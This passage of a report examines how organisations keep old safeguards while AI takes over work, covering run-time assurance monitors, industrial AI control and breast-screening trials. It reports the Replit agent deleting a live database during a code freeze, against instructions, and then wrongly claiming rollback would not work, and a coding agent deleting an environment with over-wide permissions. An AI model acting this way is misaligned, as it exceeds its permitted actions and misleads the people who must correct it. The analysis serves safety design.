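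The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts without choosing between them. Both agree that the permissions were too wide. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment, but an engineer who had to delete a working service by hand would probably stop to ask someone. Wide permissions do less harm when the people who hold them stop to ask. In an empty test environment, deleting everything and starting again is often a sensible repair, so an agent that proposes it isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

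AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This restores a barrier, but reviewers, like the fraud desk's staff, can check only a limited number of cases a day. A company could instead require approval only for commands that delete or overwrite something.

#### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which bars any change to the live system, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which included records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then said that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

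The application was new, so the old safeguard was a working practice, the code freeze. Software teams have long relied on freezes, and announcing one can be enough because colleagues understand why it matters. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation with the agent, which still had the access it needed to delete the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. An agent working on a development database then can't delete live records, however it interprets its instructions. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them.

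### A simple controller that can take over

Control engineers use a general method called run-time assurance to keep a safeguard in place while letting a less trustworthy component control the system most of the time. Aviation engineers use it too. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a version called Simplex in the 1990s.

1. Engineers define a safe region, the set of conditions that the equipment must never leave.
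2. They build a simple controller and verify that it can keep the equipment inside the region, provided it takes over early enough. It may be slow or waste energy.
3. The AI runs the equipment in normal conditions.
4. Before each AI command takes effect, a monitor calculates the worst condition it could lead to.
5. If the simple controller could still recover from there, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the simple controller takes over.

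Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, not the trained model. They can also retrain or replace the model without repeating that verification, as long as the equipment stays the same.

#### A tank that must not overflow

In one example, a tank overflows at 200 cm, and the AI can open or close the inlet valve. With the valve open, the level rises by at most 3 cm a second. The monitor checks every two seconds, the valve takes five seconds to close, and the level sensor can be wrong by 2 cm. The simple controller's only action is to close the valve.

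If the monitor allows the AI to keep the valve open, the water can rise for two seconds before the next check and for five more while the valve closes. So

highest possible level = reading + sensor error + fastest rise × (time to next check + closing time).

With these numbers, that is the reading plus 23 cm (2 + 3 × 7). Suppose a fault makes the AI keep the valve open whatever the level.

| Time | Reading | Highest possible level if the valve stays open until the next check | Monitor's response |
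|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 170 cm | 193 cm | Lets the AI continue |
| 2 seconds | 176 cm | 199 cm | Lets the AI continue |
| 4 seconds | 182 cm | 205 cm | Hands control to the simple controller |

By the ninth second, the valve has closed and the level has risen by at most another 15 cm, so the reading is at most 197 cm and the true level at most 199 cm. The valve keeps the tank from overflowing without anyone needing to know what was wrong with the AI.

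The protection reduces the tank's usable capacity, because the AI can't keep filling it above a reading of 177 cm. If the valve took 15 seconds to close, the limit would fall to 147 cm. A cautious monitor will therefore sometimes intervene when the AI was about to close the valve anyway. Engineers can reduce these false interventions by installing a faster valve or a better sensor, which is safer than raising the limit.

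The guarantee also depends on the numbers being right. If someone adds a second inlet pipe and the level can rise by 5 cm a second, the monitor should take over above 163 cm. A monitor still set to 177 cm would work as designed but could let the water reach 214 cm, because its design assumed the water would rise more slowly. A stuck sensor would also defeat the monitor, so a careful engineer would add a separate float switch near the top.

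Uber's system reversed the order of these steps. It detected the emergency only when avoiding the collision required more braking than it would apply. It then waited another second before alerting a person, who had a fifth of a second to act. A fallback has to take over early enough to succeed, so a person who needs two seconds to respond can't be the fallback for a hazard that appears one second away.

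### AI control in working plants

An ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has run AI with its older safeguards still in place for more than four years. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a purification tower where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not fully managed the job.

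ENEOS and its supplier Yokogawa trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results. They trained it on a simulator that engineers had built from plant data. Operators then reviewed the model's recommendations for six months and manually entered the ones they accepted. The model began controlling the valves directly only after those six months.

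In the first long trial, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year it coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C, and it used about 40% less steam than manual control.

ENEOS kept the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, set fixed limits on what the AI model could do, and let operators switch back to the conventional control system at any time. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". ENEOS also used the AI to take over a repetitive manual job rather than to replace controllers that already worked well.

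Yokogawa sponsored the article, and the figures come from ENEOS. Sakura reported no model-related problems in four years, but the article does not say how often the fixed limits constrained the model, so outsiders can't tell how often, if ever, it needed the safeguards. Four years without problems also doesn't show that they are very rare. If problems occurred at random at an average rate of three every four years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. An interlock that guards against a rare explosion therefore has to stay in place long after a trial first looks successful.

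Google's data centres are an earlier example. In 2016 its AI company DeepMind reported that following a model's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. In 2018 Google let a model control the cooling directly. Every five minutes the model used readings from thousands of sensors to choose new settings, and the data centre's own control system checked them against the operators' limits before applying them. Operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30% under this arrangement, less than the 2016 figure, and operators deliberately kept the model within narrow limits.

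*Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems* (Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, 2026) proposes stricter rules for particle accelerators and nuclear fuel plants. A conventional safety layer would have sole authority to enforce limits, and no AI action would reach the plant without its approval. The system must simulate each action first, and the AI must act much more slowly than the machine can react. Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze work for Transmutex, which has been pitching such systems to the industry, and the summary of their talk gives no performance figures.

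### What the 2025 guidance asks of operators

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 asks operators of critical infrastructure to keep a way back from AI. It is voluntary. Its main requests on safeguards are:

- Provide failsafes that return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control.
- Set thresholds for performance and safety below which the plant goes back to the non-AI system.
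- Record a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup.
- Limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved.
- Add the AI's possible failures to existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace it.
- Obtain control from suppliers over when AI features in their products are on or off.
- Log the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of human users and other machines.

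On language models the agencies are blunter, saying that operators "almost certainly" should not use them to make safety decisions.

The requested separate identity would have helped in a case like Kiro's, where the AI tools reportedly shared the engineer's permissions. A company that gives an agent its own account can deny that account permission to delete and can later see which actions the agent took.

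The agencies let each operator set its own thresholds, which is sensible because a dam and a bakery need different ones. But this leaves the hardest part to the operators, who can comply on paper by naming manual control as the fallback, even if nobody on the night shift has run the plant by hand for years.

### Where nobody can draw the safe region

Run-time assurance needs a boundary that a monitor can measure and a fallback that is safe when the monitor's reading is uncertain, but some tasks have neither.

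| Task | Can a monitor detect the boundary? | Is there a safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a tank | Yes, from the level | Usually, by closing the inlet |
| Driving a car | Partly, if the sensors correctly locate what is ahead | Often, by braking, though a car behind may be too close |
| Changing a database | Partly, since a deletion is easy to recognise but a subtly wrong entry is not | Usually, by refusing the command and asking a person |
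| Diagnosing a patient | Rarely, since the right answer may emerge days later | Often not, since withholding treatment can also do harm |

Closing a tank's inlet is not always harmless either, because pressure may build up in the pipe behind it. But engineers can measure that pressure and include it in the safe region. A doctor who suspects sepsis has no equivalent reading. If a risk score wrongly rates a patient with sepsis as healthy, a monitor could overrule it only by detecting the sepsis itself, and a monitor that could do that would make the score unnecessary.

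A hospital could keep its old sepsis rule and send an alert whenever either the rule or the new score flagged a patient. This would catch some patients the score missed, but it would also send more alerts to an assistant who may already have too many. The old rule would be a second check, but it also makes errors, so it would not give a guarantee as the tank's monitor does.

Some parts of medical work have measurable limits. Prescribing software can block a dose ten times too high for a child's weight, like the one Felicity received, whether a person or software ordered it. That limit should stay when AI starts to suggest prescriptions, although it would not block a normal dose of a drug that the child did not need.

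## Whether a half-replaced process is worse than either whole

When an organisation keeps old safeguards beside a new AI component, some researchers think the mixing is itself the hazard. People may follow the AI when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and so do worse together than the better of the two would alone. If so, each task should go wholly to people or wholly to AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar make a similar proposal for medical imaging. They want radiologists and AI to divide the work instead of having AI assist with all of it, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*.

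A half-replaced process is worse than either whole only if it does worse than both the old process, which usually means people alone, and AI alone. The fraud desk did worse than the old process, but a half-replaced process could also do better than the old one and still do worse than AI alone.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports its results in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

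| People with AI, compared with | Average *g* | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
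| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people and AI working together therefore did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. Results varied enormously and depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice.

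Going by the hotel result, a company that now relies on people would gain 14 points by adding AI and 18 by using AI alone. The meta-analysis shows that where the AI is better than people, keeping a person in charge often makes the process less accurate than the AI alone, but it does not show that a half-replaced process is usually worse than the old one. A company may still have to accept the lower accuracy, because law or safety rules can forbid full automation.

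Only three of the experiments tested the remedy of dividing the work in advance between people and the AI. Their average gain was 0.22, small enough to be due to chance.

The typical experiment was also quite unlike a real job. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants usually worked through about 30 cases in one session and never learned whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human–AI combination did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* of 0.12). Without feedback it did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger where the AI explained its output (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None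 of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

Nearly all of this work predates today's language models. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested a newer system and found that doctors diagnosed much more accurately with it than without it, whether they saw its suggestions while thinking or only after reaching their own diagnosis. But beating unassisted people is the easier test, and people working with AI usually passed it in the older experiments too. They fell furthest behind AI alone when the AI was better than the person, which will happen more often as models improve.

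### Why good advice did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of why mixing human and AI work disappoints. Rajpurkar is a co-author, so it is not independent support for his position. The researchers paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. They showed the radiologists an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, and judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

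The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate, so involving them could still have helped.

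Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its prediction as separate evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. The model that best fits their answers is

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × own log odds,

where the odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that the patient does not. The evidence from the AI is how far its prediction, taken by itself, moves the log odds from the condition's usual frequency. An ideal reader would use a weight of 1 for both terms, but would first remove from the AI's evidence whatever the reader had already seen.

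Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI has detected the same shadow and also gives 30%. It has added no new information, so the estimate should stay at 30%. A reader who treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence and gave it full weight would count the shadow twice and arrive at 62%. With the weights in the formula, the answer is about 40%. Underweighting the AI reduces the harm from double counting but also discounts its good advice.

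The researchers then worked out who should diagnose each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Many more would have gone to radiologists with AI help if the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. The argument for keeping the two separate therefore depends on a human error that training might reduce.

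Later work on the same data suggests that the error is not universal and that dividing the cases brings only a modest gain. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Daniel Martin, 2026) covered a wider range of findings and measured average accuracy of 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists and those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested a rule that chose the AI, the radiologist or both for each case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule scored 0.025 higher than the best single arrangement applied to every case. When the researchers put a high enough price on radiologists' time, the rule assigned every case to the AI.

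### Double reading, and where AI fits into it

Breast screening is the strongest evidence against the claim that mixing AI with an older process is itself the hazard. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, identifies breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the best evidence of benefit, because researchers have run randomised trials in both.

Most European programmes, including Grampian's, use double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram. In Grampian only disagreements go to arbitration, but in some programmes a panel reviews every proposed recall. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but it takes roughly twice the work and still misses many. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures for 2011 to 2016 in which screening found only about 70% of cancers.

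A programme can put AI in several places.

| Place | What the AI does | Effect on radiologists' work |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Its score decides whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram | Fewer readings |
| Second reader | It replaces one of the two readers | Fewer readings, usually more arbitration |
| Extra check | It flags mammograms that radiologists have passed as normal | Extra reviews |
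| Arbitration | It shows its marks to the people who settle a disagreement | Same cases, more to consider |

MASAI, a Swedish trial, used AI to triage mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Larsen and colleagues). The radiologists could also see which spots the AI had marked as suspicious.

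Finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, give a better idea of what a programme has missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's final results.

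| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 against 93. The difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial does establish that AI support was not worse by more than 20%, the margin set in advance. AI support also cut radiologists' readings by 44%.

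The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted carefully, because the published percentages imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 versus 262), while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the other additional cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found, and finding them sooner is a benefit if early treatment works better. Some may never have needed treatment. Lund University says that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which fits early detection.

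MASAI had no group screened by AI alone, but *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of AI reading by itself and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. That specificity means about 760 false alarms among 10,000 women without cancer, compared with 150 in MASAI. The studies differ in patients and thresholds, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is fivefold. On this evidence, the half-replaced process did better than AI alone and at least as well as two radiologists, with far less work.

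### Results when radiologists choose whether to use AI

PRAIM is a larger study but a weaker test. It covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The AI tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

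Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the viewing software that contained the AI, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing, and some read the normal mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their old viewer for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function for part of the study, and because the two viewers did not reliably show each other's annotations at the meetings where radiologists settled doubtful cases. The poor connection between the old and new software therefore affected which women ended up in each group.

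This habit moved cancers into the group without AI and made the AI look worse than it was. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, an advantage of about 8%. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for who read each mammogram and how the AI had tagged it, which raised the advantage to 17.6%. Their checks support the correction, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it. Ciurescu and colleagues note that across the field, the larger and more precise gains come from studies without random assignment, as one would expect if the groups differed in other ways. MASAI is an exception, a randomized trial with a 29% increase in cancers found.

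About 60% of the extra cancers found in PRAIM, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. Eisemann and colleagues had no data yet on interval cancers, so they could not say how many of these findings helped the women.

PRAIM also gives some idea of what would happen if AI took over more of the work. Of the 1,679 cancers found by radiologists using the AI, 20 were in mammograms it had tagged as normal. In a simulation where nobody read those mammograms, detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls fell by 15%. A programme would have to decide whether the saved work justified missing those 20 cancers.

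### Seventeen ways to use one model

The GEMINI study (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*) compared 17 scenarios on the same 10,889 women in Grampian, where a software upgrade had earlier disrupted Mia's scores. It used Mia live for one task and in simulations for the others. Ordinary double reading found 106 cancers.

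The best combination, which the researchers had named as their main one in advance, works like this.

1. A radiologist and Mia each read the mammogram.
2. If both consider it normal, Mia counts as the second reader.
3. Otherwise a second radiologist reads it, and any disagreement goes to arbitration as before.
4. If the result is "no recall" but Mia's score is above a second, higher threshold, senior readers look again with Mia's marks in front of them.

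| Arrangement | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check only (live) | 11 more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| Mia as second reader when both say normal | No change | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
| Mia as second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 1 fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Best combination | 11 more | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% fewer |

The best combination did better than either of its parts would have alone. The additional cancers were all found by the extra check, which added work, while using Mia as second reader reduced it. Three other combinations found nine or ten more cancers with fewer recalls and saved slightly more work, so a service short of radiologists might reasonably prefer one of those.

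Mia alone would have been a poor replacement. At the threshold for the extra check, it would have recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with 4.5% for the radiologists. Senior readers reviewed the cases of the 1,345 women whom only Mia had flagged, mostly in under 30 seconds each, and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer.

Only the extra check affected patients. The savings come from a simulation that assumes radiologists would read just as carefully if they knew Mia was the other reader. The study also lost the images of 4,992 women because an error in the old IT system ended staff sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, before the images reached Mia.

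### Thresholds and disagreements

A programme can't predict from an average result how many women it will recall. Ciurescu and colleagues found that recalls with AI were 0.95 times the usual number on average, with a plausible range from 0.81 to 1.12. Individual programmes differed more. Recalls fell by 20.5% in a Danish region that uses AI routinely, according to de Vries and colleagues, but rose from 2.0% to 2.2% of women in MASAI's interim results. The accuracy of AI alone varied so much that Ciurescu and colleagues expect an AUC anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting, and they advise every programme to test locally.

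Part of this variation comes from the threshold for the extra check. In GEMINI, a higher one cut the number of women flagged from 1,345 to 896 but would have missed one of the 11 additional cancers. Staffing also matters. The best combination saves 31% of readings if one senior reader does each extra check, but only 19% if three do it together.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the arbitration rule. The researchers replaced the second reader with Google's model on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, then asked 22 readers to arbitrate the results under each centre's own rule.

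| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go to arbitration | Disagreements only | Every proposed recall |
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with AI as second reader | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Increase | 142% | 22% |

The model behaved almost identically at both centres. The increase was much larger at the first centre mainly because its rule had previously sent so few cases to arbitration. The researchers estimate that total reading time would still fall by at least a third at both centres, but a centre with too few arbiters could have the same problem as the fraud desk.

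The arbiters also rejected most of the extra cancer detections the AI had added. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader between them had flagged about a third of the cancers that later appeared between screenings or at the next one, while two human readers had flagged about a seventh. After arbitration, those shares fell to roughly 8% and 6%. The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer.

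The arbiters had good reasons for many of these decisions. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's position. Some arbiters compared earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and may have seen no change. Only about one in 15 of the cases they reviewed involved cancer, and they correctly cleared 2,307 women whom the AI had flagged. The final accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. The workload fell, but the other possible benefit, earlier detection, was lost when cases passed from the AI to the arbiters. GEMINI's senior readers, by contrast, had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes, and they found 11 cancers.

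### What the better combinations have in common

In the successful screening studies, someone decided beforehand which cases the AI would affect and how. In MASAI, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and radiologists did not have to decide how much help to accept in each case. In most of the laboratory experiments and in the chest X-ray study, people made that decision themselves and often got it wrong. Radiologists in PRAIM also made part of that decision, and their choices made the results harder to interpret. The critics of mixing are therefore right that dividing the work is valuable, but the work can be divided within a task, or even within a single case.

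The two sides also need to make different mistakes, just as an interlock should not share a sensor with the controller it guards against. Two readers who each miss a quarter of cancers would together miss about 6% if their mistakes were independent, but 12.5% if the second missed half of the cancers the first missed. A programme can help keep their mistakes different by hiding the AI's assessment until the radiologist has given one, as PRAIM's safety net and GEMINI's extra check did. MASAI showed radiologists the AI's marks and still had good results, so hiding them helps but evidently isn't essential.

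When an AI and a human reader make different mistakes, they disagree, and screening already had a procedure for settling disagreements. A ward that adds a sepsis score may have no such procedure. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that screening's procedure needs adjusting when AI is added, because arbiters need to know which of the AI's warnings to re-examine. Many readers in the study thought the AI was unreliable on calcium deposits and on women with earlier images, which is useful initial guidance for arbiters.

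Screening programmes also eventually learn whether their decisions were right, because they follow women for years and count interval cancers. They can then correct a threshold or retrain arbiters. Feedback may partly explain why people in some laboratory experiments used AI well. It is much harder to get in a clinic where most patients recover anyway.

These conditions are inferences from which combinations did well. No trial has removed them one at a time to see whether the benefit disappears. Screening also has advantages that are hard to copy: every case has the same form, a wrong answer rarely does harm within minutes, and there was already a second reader for the AI to replace.

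### What the trials did not test

MASAI and PRAIM each enrolled women for about 20 months, and GEMINI ran for seven. None ran long enough to show what happens to radiologists who work this way for ten years. They may grow used to the AI's marks, or read less carefully when a low score suggests nothing is there. Radiologists who train in such a programme will read fewer mammograms without AI. Eisemann and colleagues regard their data as coming from a learning phase and expect radiologists' behaviour to change.

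The studies also avoided some changes that a permanent service would face. GEMINI postponed all upgrades to its mammography machines because of the earlier trouble. Mia excluded about a tenth of the remaining mammograms as unsuitable, so a service would have to keep ordinary double reading for those women. None of the trials has shown an effect on deaths from breast cancer.

Health services have drawn different conclusions. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening, and Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that the bar for starting is "rather low". In March 2026 the UK's screening committee still did not recommend using AI this way, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). A larger British trial, EDITH, will test AI screening at sites across the country.

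Staffing may be the hardest decision to reverse. If a programme cut its radiologists in line with MASAI's 44% saving and then had to switch the AI off, the remaining staff would have about 79% more readings to do. The women in the trial had a fallback because the same service was still double reading everyone in the other group.

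## Whether transition risk can be detected in time

A hospital that adopts AI outside a trial has no comparison group to fall back on. It has to arrange its own way to return to the old system and notice in time that it needs to.

The usual proposal for detecting transition risk in time is to introduce the AI in stages. The hospital gives it a little more work at each step, monitors the results, and stops if they go wrong. Sceptics reply that serious harm is too rare to show up in a trial period and is often discovered years later, so it can't guide these decisions. Each side is right about some kinds of failure, and simple arithmetic can be used to work out which.

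### Five stages of a careful introduction

Suppose a breast-screening service wants AI to take over from one of its two readers.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The AI reads live mammograms, but nobody uses its output | A wrong threshold, unreadable images, broken connections | How staff will react to the output |
| Parallel use | Two people still read everything and also see the AI's output | Whether staff follow, ignore or misread it | How people read once the other reader has gone |
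| Limited release | The AI replaces a reader at one site | The real workload and the arbitration queue | Rare harm, and trouble on other sites' machines |
| Full use | The AI replaces a reader everywhere, but the service keeps enough staff to go back | Differences between sites, and some slower outcomes | Whether the service can manage without a fallback |
| Retirement of the old step | The service gives up the second reader for good | Jobs the old step did that nobody had listed | How patients would have fared under the old process |

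South Birmingham's screening service tried silent running with Mia, the model tested in Grampian. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, describe eight months in which Mia ran alongside the usual two readers. The readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had breast cancer. Mia had not flagged 20 of those 78 for recall.

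In a live service, a human reader would still have seen those 20 mammograms, and arbiters would have settled any disagreement, though the silent data can't show how they would have ruled. The service also looked at 604 other disagreements, apparently women whom only Mia had flagged. Staff recalled six of these women and found two cancers. Few doctors would be comfortable ignoring such findings, but once staff act on them, the run is no longer fully silent.

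In a limited release, the old step can be kept as a later check on the AI. The American Medical Association describes three hospitals where emergency physicians at night use an AI reading of an X-ray to decide what happens to a patient, and a radiologist reviews the findings in the morning. A patient may still go home with a missed fracture, but the hospital can find out within hours.

The final stage is the hardest to undo and the easiest to rush. Old steps often serve purposes that nobody has written down. At eight of nine British screening services that Google's researchers interviewed, readers used paper worksheets to see which step each mammogram needed. Staff also used the worksheets to check that each woman got the right result, and this check could be lost if the paper were abolished because it looked obsolete.

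A hospital also needs to decide what evidence it needs before ending each stage. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog, quotes a doctor at UCHealth, a Colorado hospital group, who says its AI agents start in a "shadow-like mode" and gain autonomy only once they have proved accurate. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) similarly advises extending autonomy based on evidence rather than confidence. Neither source gives a numerical threshold for accuracy.

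### Google's silent run in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives the fullest account of silent running. Google's researchers and their health service partners began with old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British services, most screened in 2015 and 2016. They followed the women's records for 39 months to count cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one.

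| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught (sensitivity) | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Women without cancer cleared (specificity) | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women recalled | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

The sensitivities look low because they include cancers that nobody found at the time. The AI flagged a quarter of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. In a simulation where it replaced the second reader, total reading time fell by 32% and services found at least 17.7% more cancers, although arbitration readings rose by 60%. The AI did especially well on women attending for the first time, recalling 7.1% of them compared with the first reader's 11.8%.

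The researchers ran the AI silently, although a service might reasonably have switched it on after those results. From November 2023 to February 2024, it read 9,266 cases at two London services, with 12 screening sites between them, and its output affected nobody's care. The researchers had set limits requiring the AI's recall rate to stay within two percentage points of the first reader's and arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. They checked after about two weeks.

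| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The silent run quickly showed that the AI was at least seven points above the first reader at both services. The researchers then used the new data to raise the threshold, which cut the gap to two points at one service but only to 5.3 points at the other, still well over their limit.

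The original threshold came from images about eight years older than the ones the AI was now reading. Since then, the services had acquired newer mammography machines, and the human readers had become less likely to recall healthy women. The mix of patients also varied from week to week. As with the Grampian upgrade, the AI's scores had shifted, but it still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both datasets.

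The old data had contained a warning sign, because the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. But only 4,692 women had been imaged on the newer machine, too few to change the average recall rate much.

The silent run also revealed mundane obstacles that would have stopped a launch. The national screening software could not import AI results automatically, and it required a reason for every recall, which the AI did not supply.

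The run could not show whether the AI made women safer. Readers never saw the AI's output, so we don't know how they would have reacted to it. Screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 cases, and the researchers estimate that a fair test of a single group, such as one ethnic group, needs 150 to 200 cancers. If they follow these women for 39 months as well, the last results will arrive in May 2027, more than three years after the run ended. They used the recall rate because it was available within two weeks.

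### What 3,000 cases without harm can show

Suppose a hospital pilots an AI on 3,000 patients and none comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm is *p*, then

chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A serious-harm rate of *p* is hard to rule out as long as the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* cases at that rate is above 5%. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is almost exactly 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After a pilot of 3,000 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that treats 30,000 patients a year would seriously harm 30 of them annually.

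Ruling out a harm rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without harm, and ruling out one above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000.

Drug regulators have the same problem. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that pre-approval studies of a new drug seldom include more than 3,000 people, so rare side effects become apparent only once many more patients are taking it. They want AI to be monitored in a similar way after approval, with reports from anyone who comes into contact with the system, including patients.

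The rule also assumes that somebody notices every harm. If staff recognise only a share *s* of them, then

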